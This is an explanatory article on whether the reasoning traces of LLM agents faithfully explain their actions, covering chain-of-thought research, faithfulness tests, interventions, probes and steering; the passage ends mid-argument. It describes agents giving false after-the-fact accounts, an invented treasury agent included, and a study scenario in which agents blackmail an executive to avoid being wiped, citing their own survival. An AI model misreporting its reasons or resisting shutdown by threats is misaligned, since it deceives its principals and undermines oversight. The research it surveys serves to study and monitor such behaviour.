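# Reasoning traces as explanations of decisions by autonomous LLM agents

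## What is a reasoning trace, and when does it explain a decision?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a description of a situation and writes text, a surrounding program executes part of that text as commands, such as a trade, a payment or a database query, and the model continues from the results. Such agents trade, set prices, buy services and operate software. They usually also write sentences around their commands that set out considerations for what they do, and this text is called a reasoning trace. Because the trace is in ordinary language, it is the obvious place to look for why an agent acted as it did, but the surrounding program executes the commands whether or not the trace is true.

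### Origins

Researchers first asked language models for written reasoning because it improved the answers. An early form was the "scratchpad" of Nye and colleagues, a space for intermediate computations. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as a forerunner of later methods. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with a few worked examples that showed written steps before the answer. The models then wrote their own steps, and the largest ones more than doubled their scores on a set of math word problems. The paper called this chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that nobody could yet fully characterise the computations behind an answer.

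Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, extended the method to agents by letting the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, their agents beat agents trained for the task by 34 and 10 percentage points. They too presented the traces as explanations, which people could read "to understand the decision basis of model actions". A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed the gains to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and found that they did not come from interleaving reasoning with actions.

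From 2024 developers began to train models to reason at length without any prompting, starting with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In one common recipe, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, the model attempts problems, a simple program checks the final answers, and training reinforces whatever text led to correct ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see an advantage for readers in this. Prompted reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else a model writes, whereas training of this kind rewards the outcome and touches the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning may therefore contain things that a polished answer would not, such as an intention to misbehave. (Some providers hide or summarise it, so that users never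 see the original.)

### The agent loop

Yao and colleagues use a notation that shows exactly where the text fits in the loop. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ. The context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), contains this observation and all earlier observations and actions. The model draws its next action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). An ordinary agent chooses its actions from a set *A* of commands. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so that writing a sentence also counts as an action.

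A sentence from *L* changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. It is added to the context, giving *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the model computes its next step from this longer context. The sentence can therefore affect the next command, but the loop doesn't guarantee that it will, because the context also contains instructions, data and earlier results.

When the agent issues a command, the system executes it, records it and returns the result as a new observation. An agent's run is a chain of many such steps. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) describes the run as a trajectory of states, actions and observations, and argues that the whole trajectory needs explaining because an error at one step may not show up until several steps later.

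### One sale, four texts

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's treasury agent manages a €50 million portfolio under standing instructions that limit any single holding to 10% of the total. The agent sells the company's entire stake in a listed supplier. Four kinds of text are relevant to that sale.

| Kind of text | When, and for whom | In the treasury case |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Before the order, addressed to no one | "Supplier stake: 400,000 shares at €20 = €8m, 16% of portfolio. Limit is 10%. Over the limit. Sell the position." |
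| Stated rationale | With the order, for the finance director | "I sold our supplier shares because the holding had grown past the 10% limit." |
| After-the-fact account | Three weeks later, when the finance director asks why the whole stake went | "I compared a partial sale with a full sale, and the full sale was cheaper in fees." |
| Execution log | As events happen, written by the surrounding system | 09:00:04 read portfolio. 09:00:09 read news feed (five items, one headed "Broker downgrades supplier"). 09:00:31 order: sell 400,000. 09:00:33 filled at €19.90. |

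The reasoning trace consists of the private reasoning (called the chain of thought in earlier papers) and the stated rationale. The after-the-fact account is new text that the model generates in answer to a new question, and it doesn't have to draw on anything that happened on the morning of the sale. The log gives reason to doubt the account here, because the agent never looked up any fees and its private reasoning contains no comparison. More generally, Chaduvula and colleagues note that traces are self-reported, and become more reliable once someone has matched each stated intention with the command and the result that followed.

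According to the log, the broker's downgrade came 22 seconds before the order, but the timing may be a coincidence. To find out, an engineer could rerun the morning many times without the downgrade headline. This is an intervention, an experiment that changes an input, the reasoning text or the model's internal state to see whether the action changes. Suppose the agent then sells 150,000 shares, exactly enough to bring the stake down to 10%, and sells all 400,000 only when the headline is present. That would show that the headline turned a partial sale into a full one, although it appears in none of the agent's three accounts.

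### What an explanation should do

Two accounts of explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* fit the treasury case well. Michael Strevens starts with everything that influenced an event and removes whatever made no difference to whether it occurred. James Woodward requires an explanation to help answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Both accounts exclude irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wire when explaining the electric field around it, because a wire of another colour would have the same field. By that standard, an explanation of the full sale should include the headline and can omit the other four news items if deleting them changes nothing.

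A good explanation also depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, the thing they had expected. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for such cases, which is that the explanation must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

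The stated rationale in the treasury case fails in this way. The finance director wants to know why the agent sold everything instead of only the excess. The 10% limit is present in both histories, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but the headline can. If she had asked why the agent sold its holding in the supplier instead of another holding, the limit might have been the right answer.

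Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who dispute that all explanation is contrastive. They hold that some why-questions have no foil and call for an unbroken causal chain. Even if they are right, contrastive explanation is useful for studying agents, because an investigator can use the foil to decide what to vary in a rerun.

Miller also separates explanation from justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. For example, "The holding had grown past the limit" is a fair justification for selling some shares. Miller also holds that a raw causal record is not yet an explanation, because a lay reader cannot be expected to pick the one or two causes that matter out of a long chain. Giving the finance director the execution log would therefore not explain the decision, though some methods build explanations from logs.

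### Who asks, and what for

The finance director represents the agent's principal, the company it acts for. Miller reports an old finding from social psychology that people seek explanations in order to predict and control what happens next, and she is a typical case. She may leave everything as it is if the limit caused the sale, but may want to cut off the news feed if a headline caused it. The agent's developer has a narrower aim, to find the step where a run went wrong and fix it.

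A trading partner buying the 400,000 shares is in a harder position and would like to know whether the seller is trimming an oversized holding or selling ahead of bad news. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a similar problem between a trader agent and a risk-manager agent, where the same trade can be a hedge or a speculation. Reasons could help to tell the two apart, but writing a false one takes almost no effort, so the receiving agent relies mainly on specific claims that it can check. A regulator would use an explanation to decide whether the sale broke a rule and who should be held responsible. Here a false account is worse than none, because it closes an inquiry that should stay open.

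The explainer and the person asking can also have different interests. Miller observes that an explainer who wants to win the other's trust may do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation than with the true one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two terms from earlier work that were sometimes conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge acts on it with confidence.

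The treasury agent's stated rationale is highly plausible, and every fact in it is true: the limit exists, the holding exceeded it and the arithmetic is right. But it is a false explanation of why the agent sold the whole stake. A reader who believed it would expect the agent to sell 150,000 shares the next time the holding exceeded the limit, and would be wrong whenever a bad headline was in the feed.

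A real model made a similar error on a much simpler task. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

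Nobody could have caught that by reading the answer carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

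Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful trace. Causal relevance means that the steps affect the conclusion. If the agent would still sell after "over the limit" was changed to "under the limit", that step did not affect its decision. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the reasoning, not another source. Completeness means that the trace includes every critical cause, and soundness means that the steps follow by correct standards of reasoning. The treasury agent's private reasoning is incomplete. It is also unsound, because being over a limit is no reason to sell the whole position.

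Soundness is an odd requirement to include in this list. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason badly, and a faithful trace of bad reasoning would be unsound. The causal requirements also suit private reasoning better than the other texts. An account written after an action cannot have caused it but might still be true, so the test for such an account has to be whether the factors it names made a difference to the action.

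Completeness is the most disputed of the four. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that putting a model's widely distributed computation into a sequence of sentences must leave things out, so an omission may show only that a trace is incomplete. In their experiments on fairly small models, a hint could still influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned it. This is a fair point and affects how far to trust the steps a trace does contain, but it would not help the finance director, who needed the one factor that was missing.

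Jacovi and Goldberg expected disputes of this sort because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's reasoning. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and calls their validation an open problem. Even so, many researchers rely on written reasoning as a true account of the model's workings. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and 217 of them relied on it in this way, either in their method or in a claim about safety. Among the 35 papers on medical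 AI, the share was 40%.

### Working and report

A model may need its reasoning text to reach a decision, as a person needs to write down the figures in a long multiplication that is too big to do in their head. Or the text may be a report on a decision that the model could have reached without it.

Korbak and colleagues explain why some reasoning has to be done in text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers for each word. A result from a late layer can return to an early one for further processing only if the model writes it down and reads it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. On easier tasks, models may still reason in writing out of what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, but that text is not guaranteed to be part of the computation that produces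 the answer.

Wei and colleagues' original experiments already showed both relations. When their prompts put the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning at all, which suggests that the answers depended on the steps before them. Printing a row of dots in place of the steps did not help either, so the benefit did not come from the extra computing time alone. But on problems that take a single step, written reasoning helped little or made results slightly worse. Noticing that 16% is more than 10% takes a single step, so the treasury agent's lines about the limit could easily be a report.

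Reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer may still explain that answer poorly. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025, though, that a model that needs its reasoning to do a task cannot easily keep what matters out of it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether necessary reasoning is also a good explanation, using thyroid diagnoses by an open model with 8 billion parameters. They kept only cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer at once, so the reasoning was necessary. Then they removed one fact about the patient, resampled the reasoning up to thousands of times, and compared how often the correct diagnosis came up with the fact (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). The fraction (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the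 fact influenced. If a diagnosis came up in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

The average bound was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical attribute labelled "query on thyroxine". The written reasoning almost never gave either as a factor.

Bürger and colleagues tested when these facts influenced the model by adding each fact only at the point where the model had settled on its answer, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute, so most of the influence had to occur earlier, by shifting the reasoning as the model wrote it. A headline could likewise shift each line of a treasury agent's calculation without appearing in any of them.

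Bürger and colleagues expect models to disclose a factor again when they must spend many consecutive steps mainly on it. Emmons and colleagues probably tested this situation. Bürger and colleagues used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the larger models behind commercial agents.

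## Does an agent's action follow from the reasoning it writes?

An agent can depart from its reasoning by writing a conclusion that the reasoning does not support, or by writing a conclusion and then doing something else. The treasury agent did the first. Its reasoning supported only a partial sale, but it concluded that it should sell the whole stake and then sold it.

Measuring both steps requires a task in which someone can work out what the reasoning implies. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) uses poker, where this is possible, to measure each step separately.

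### The poker study

Wang tested three models at Texas Hold'em: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, the only one with built-in training to reason at length. Each model played 200 hands against itself, filling all four seats at a table with different instructions for each seat. In one seat, the model had to give only an action. In another, it had to reason step by step and then write a line stating its decision. The prompts for the other two seats prescribed a tight, aggressive style of play and a rule for deciding.

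The rule compares two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning the pot, which Wang estimated with 500 random simulations per decision. Pot odds are the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after the player has paid:

pot odds = call ÷ (pot + call)

A player following Wang's reference rule folds if equity is below the pot odds, raises if it is more than 5 percentage points above them, and otherwise calls.

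The agents nearly always made the move they had announced. When Wang read the conclusion from the explicit decision line, it differed from the action in 0.7% of Haiku's decisions, 1.4% of DeepSeek's and 1.8% of Gemini's, though only 62% of DeepSeek's responses contained the line. When Wang instead used a simple program to search the free text for phrases such as "should raise", Haiku seemed to contradict itself 26.4% of the time and Gemini 22.0%. The program took the last such phrase it found, which could refer to a move the agent had considered and rejected. A high reported rate of self-contradiction may therefore result from the method used to extract the conclusions.

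Wang examined the earlier step, from reasoning to conclusion, by having the agents write four labelled lines before each action: their estimate of equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Of Haiku's 1,928 usable decisions, 62.1% matched the reference rule. Its errors were split roughly evenly among three sources, while DeepSeek's were distributed quite differently.

| Source of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
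|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 15 points | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicts the agent's own numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline hand | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The pot odds are 16.7% when, for example, the pot holds 50 chips and calling takes 10, since 10 ÷ 60 = 16.7%. If nobody bets again, a player who calls with 42% equity puts in 10 chips and gets back 25.2 on average (42% of 60), so calling is clearly better than folding. But under the rule, the agent should raise whenever its equity exceeds 21.7%, and 42% is almost twice that. Haiku wrote out the rule correctly but decided to call, then explained that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

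The numbers explain why Haiku called rather than folded, but not why it didn't raise. That choice apparently depended on a judgement about the opponents that isn't part of the rule.

Haiku contradicted its own numbers and rule in this way 218 times, and in all but one case it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. A model that could not compare two numbers would err in both directions. Wang suspected that Haiku was hedging out of habit, and tested this by telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. The share of decisions that contradicted the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Nearly all the remaining contradictions were still on the cautious side.

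Hedging may not fully explain the one-sided pattern. Wang's prompt dictated the rule word for word, and the rule is a crude one that tells players to raise very often. A good player who disagreed with it would also mostly call instead of raising, so the pattern could reflect sound poker sense as well as timidity. Either way, the labelled lines misdescribed how Haiku chose its move, and anyone who used them to predict its play would have expected too many raises.

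An older experiment, reported in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), found a larger gap between calculation and action. It gave Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, a set of buttons with unknown payouts. The model was told to calculate a score for each button that rewards both high past payouts and having rarely been tried, and then to press the button with the highest score. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But after a correct calculation, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried more often than the best button overall (58% against 21%). The model did not state a separate conclusion, so these figures do not show whether it drew the wrong conclusion from its calculation or failed to act on the right one.

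Training models to reason seems to narrow the gap between what they judge necessary and what they do. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, on tasks that always require an outside tool. The ordinary version often judged correctly that it needed the tool but didn't call it. This was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the version trained to reason, the difference was only 1.96 points.

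### Matching a conclusion by copying it

In the poker study, the agent wrote its decision on one line and the command shortly after. A language model can very easily copy a word from a few lines earlier, so the agreement of about 99% between the two is weak evidence of what caused the decision. The model could have chosen to call before it wrote any of the four lines.

Acting on written reasoning is harder for an agent that operates a phone, because it has to turn "click the confirm button" into a tap in the right place on the screen. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, used a second model to infer which action each piece of reasoning implied, then compared that action with the correct one and the one the agent took. In 14 of 18 combinations of agent and test set, the reasoning implied the correct action more often than the agent took it. Larger agents did better,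 but even one with 72 billion parameters reasoned to the correct action and then took a wrong one in more than 10% of steps. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the second model also saw the screen and could fill in gaps in vague reasoning.

Dong and colleagues also found steps in which the agent took the correct action after reasoning that implied a wrong one. They attribute these steps to shortcuts learned in training, which let the agent choose an action from the screen without using its reasoning. A correct action therefore does not guarantee that the agent's reasoning was sound or that the agent used it.

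### Interventions on the text

The direct way to find out whether reasoning affects an action is to change the reasoning. There are four common methods.

| Method | What the researcher does | In the treasury case |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the action at once | Stops after "Limit is 10%" |
| Editing | Changes or inserts a statement | Turns "over the limit" into "under the limit" |
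| Swapping | Substitutes reasoning written for a different situation | Uses the reasoning from a day when the stake was only 8% of the portfolio |
| Resampling | Goes back to a sentence and has the model write on from there many times | Restarts 100 times just before "Sell the position" and counts the full sales |

Truncating a model's reasoning changes the form of the text as well as its content, and the model may react to either. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines this problem in models that decide whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so the truncation result alone doesn't show that the decisions depended on the content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than the filler did, so the content had a modest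 influence.

Deleting a step from an agent's run creates a similar difficulty, because the model then has to continue from a history unlike those it normally produces. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) therefore resamples the step instead of deleting it. The paper also points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision and still matter greatly, because it changed what the agent chose to do next. Opening the news feed could be such a step in the treasury case.

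### Swapped reasoning and locked files

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested swapping on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background program switched a file between locked and unlocked and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history in its prompt, but only by combining several events.

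Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first. To test whether the content of the reasoning was responsible, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved situations and varied the text before the command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts with no reasoning, 47% with a row of dots as long as its usual reasoning, and 6% with its own reasoning. With an accurate table of every file's lock, the rate was 32%, because the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. The reasoning evidently both kept track of the locks and connected them to the commands that the rules allowed.

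The researchers built pairs of histories that were identical except that one file was locked in one version and unlocked in the other. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and the researchers then swapped the two texts. Before the swap, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When it was given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the unlocked file in 41 of 104 pairs before the swap and the locked file in 41 after it.

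The same reasoning led the agent to move the file in 43 of 114 pairs when moving it was not allowed, and in only 45 when it was. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs. The action depended almost entirely on the reasoning, even though the prompt still gave the true state of the lock.

In a harder version, the lock switched once before the decision, so the agent had to update the value it first read. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped text, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 with its own reasoning. The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, but this model rarely moved the file whichever version it reasoned about (7 and 12 of 303 pairs), so a swap could hardly have shown an effect.

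Mouseli and Moayedi also edited only the sentences about the lock, which changed the move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan it had written instead of working out the action again from the facts above it, much as Haiku, when playing poker, acted on its decision line and not on its numbers. Swapping a whole trace therefore shows that the action depends on the trace, but not that each statement in it contributed.

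Two other experiments found similar effects. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small maze with a key and a locked door. In 396 trials, they combined the description of one situation with the beginning of the reasoning from another and asked for a move at once. On average, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and only 13 to 16% to the move it had originally made in the situation described. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested an agent that navigates by camera. Replacing its reasoning cut the accuracy of its navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%, on a scale that combines missed and mistaken choices. Accuracy fell by about as much in a second intervention, which tested whether the agent was merely copying words such as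 "turn right". But when the agent had to plot an exact path instead, the average error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, so some of an agent's outputs may depend on its written reasoning much more than others.

### Contradicted reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study tested an agent based on GPT-4o with questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh replaced the first step of the agent's reasoning with a statement that contradicted it, had the agent rewrite the remaining steps, and compared the new answer with the old one.

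The score is φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*), where *a* is the original answer, *a*\* is the new one, and *S* is their similarity in meaning, rated from 0 to 1 by another language model. In one example, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate, but its answer about global warming barely changed. The similarity was 0.97, so φ was 0.03. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the similarity exceeds a set threshold even though the contradiction was strong.

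| Type of question | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

Khanzadeh calls the traces "reasoning theater" and takes the results as proof that the model's stored knowledge drives the answers. The figures warrant caution because the paper first mentions 500 questions but later describes an audit of 30 traces, with violations in 77% of them, and the three percentages in the table cannot all come from 30 traces.

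The interpretation of a low φ is also doubtful. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. In such a run, the answer may well depend on the reasoning, because later steps corrected the planted sentence. A low φ means that one false sentence did not change the answer, which could happen because the agent ignored its reasoning or because it read it carefully and fixed the error.

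von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show how common such repairs are. They disturbed the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve, for instance by adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early disturbances did more damage than late ones. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", and in some settings the disturbance more than tripled the length of the reasoning. A model that paid no attention to its own text would have had no reason to write so much more of it.

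### Do stated motives matter?

Resampling avoids some of these problems because the model writes the replacement text itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether an agent's stated motive influences what it does. In their scenario, a fictional one from Lynch and colleagues, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the agent at five o'clock. Some models threaten to expose him. Their reasoning sometimes includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like confessions of motive.

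Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail. For every sentence in a trace, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and compared the outcomes with and without a sentence of that meaning.

Models tend to repeat themselves, so if a researcher removes "Over the limit" from the treasury agent's reasoning, the agent may write "this exceeds the limit" two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the trace. They defined a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this took, and measured the sentence's effect only in runs where the idea was absent.

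Removing sentences about self-preservation took one to four attempts and hardly affected the outcome. The effect, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, was between 0.001 and 0.003. A shift in the rate of blackmail from 50% to 54% would give about 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to say that his affair would come out, had a larger effect and were harder to remove.

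Plans unsurprisingly matter more, since a plan to blackmail someone is already very close to the act. The finding about self-preservation is more useful, because a reader would naturally take a sentence about self-preservation as the explanation for the blackmail. But the experiment removed a sentence, and a tendency towards self-preservation could affect the agent in every run whether or not it wrote that sentence. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether the models act to preserve themselves. A further test would be to remove the threat of the wipe from the emails and see whether the blackmail stops.

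*Thought Branches* also reports an experiment similar to a swap. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, along with increasingly long portions of these traces. The more of a trace the model received, the more often it chose the wrong answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. As in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid diagnoses, the unmentioned factor influenced the answer through the reasoning.

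### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. GPT-4o can answer a question about global warming without writing out its reasoning, so it can still reach the answer when that reasoning is corrupted. The small Qwen models needed the text more, since without reasoning they broke the rule in nearly half of their attempts. Khanzadeh's results fit this explanation, as contradictions changed far more answers in mathematics than in science. A stronger model may need the text less, so a result from one model may not hold for a stronger one on the same task.

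The experiments also differed in how much chance the models had to recover. Mouseli and Moayedi placed a complete foreign trace directly before the command, and Okcu and colleagues asked for a move as soon as the foreign text ended. Khanzadeh's agent could keep writing after the contradiction and correct it. An agent in ordinary use can usually keep writing too, so the swaps probably overstate how easily one stray error in its reasoning would change its action.

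Studies that insert handwritten text into a reasoning trace and see no change may underestimate how much the reasoning matters. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on average, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the blackmail. Text from other contexts can still have strong effects, as the swapped traces did in the file and maze experiments.

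Training also affects how often a model's action follows the reasoning it is given. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test in which a model read a plausible but wrong argument for the worse of two actions in a text-based household game, then chose between them. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of 400 cases, and a version trained with the paper's method followed it in 28.25%. The trained version still used its own reasoning to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% without it. Most users would prefer the trained version because it is harder to mislead, but a test that counts every unchanged action as a sign of unfaithful reasoning would rate it below the original.

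A changed action is stronger evidence than an unchanged one, but it shows only that the text can redirect the agent, not that the text determined the action in an undisturbed run. Okcu and colleagues inserted a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, but in only 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more.

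## Is the decision made before the reasoning is written?

An agent may already lean towards an action before it writes any reasoning. The treasury agent could have been going to sell everything as soon as it read the headline, in which case its lines about the limit would not have affected the decision. Editing the reasoning cannot rule this out, so researchers have looked for the decision in the numbers a model computes before it starts to write.

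### Probes and steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from such a list. To train one, researchers run the model on many tasks and save the activations from one layer at one position, such as the end of the prompt. They label each list with what the model went on to do, for example whether it called a tool. The probe then learns a weight for each number and computes

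*p* = σ(**w** · **x**)

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. The result, *p*, is the estimated probability of a tool call.

Researchers test the probe on tasks that were not in its training data. They usually score it by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher *p* to a random case that ended in a tool call than to a random case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

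A high score shows that the activations contain information about the coming action, but the model might not use that information. Steering is an intervention that tests whether it does. Researchers average the activations from cases that ended in a tool call (**μ**₊) and from cases that did not (**μ**₋), then subtract one average from the other:

**v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

While the model runs, they add a multiple of this difference to its activations **h**:

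**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

A positive α should make a tool call more likely, and a negative α less likely. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) before tool calls and (1, 2) otherwise. Then **v** would be (2, −1), and steering with α = 4 would add 8 to the first activation and subtract 4 from the second.

### The tool-call experiment

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. For each request in two test sets, the model could call a tool or reply without one. In the first set, When2Call, a tool call is right in about 57% of cases, and in the others the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it cannot help. The second set, based on the BFCL benchmark, mixes requests that the available tools can meet with requests that they cannot.

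Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The scores dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then climbed back to almost 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did.

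The researchers then steered each model on 100 new tasks per direction. At the strongest setting, the share of decisions that flipped varied widely.

| Direction and test set | Qwen3-4B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a tool call, When2Call | 62% | 21% |
| Towards a tool call, BFCL | 53% | 79% |
| Away from a tool call, When2Call | 49% | 11% |
| Away from a tool call, BFCL | 26% | 58% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%.) As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no decisions, so the flips in the main experiment did not come simply from disturbing the model.

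In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The probe estimated a 0.16 probability of a tool call. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play the song. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the request was about music and not volume, but then wrote, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and made that call.

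Steering in the other direction made the model justify not acting. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model wrote a few sentences and then searched for one. The steered model wrote nearly three times as much, questioned whether the tool also needed the name of the state, and asked the user for more details. In both examples, the added vector caused the model's action, although the trace gives a different reason for it.

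Two other language models classified how the reasoning changed, and they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

These results show that steering can change a decision and that the model often writes a justification for the new one. They are weaker evidence that the decision normally exists before the reasoning, for two reasons.

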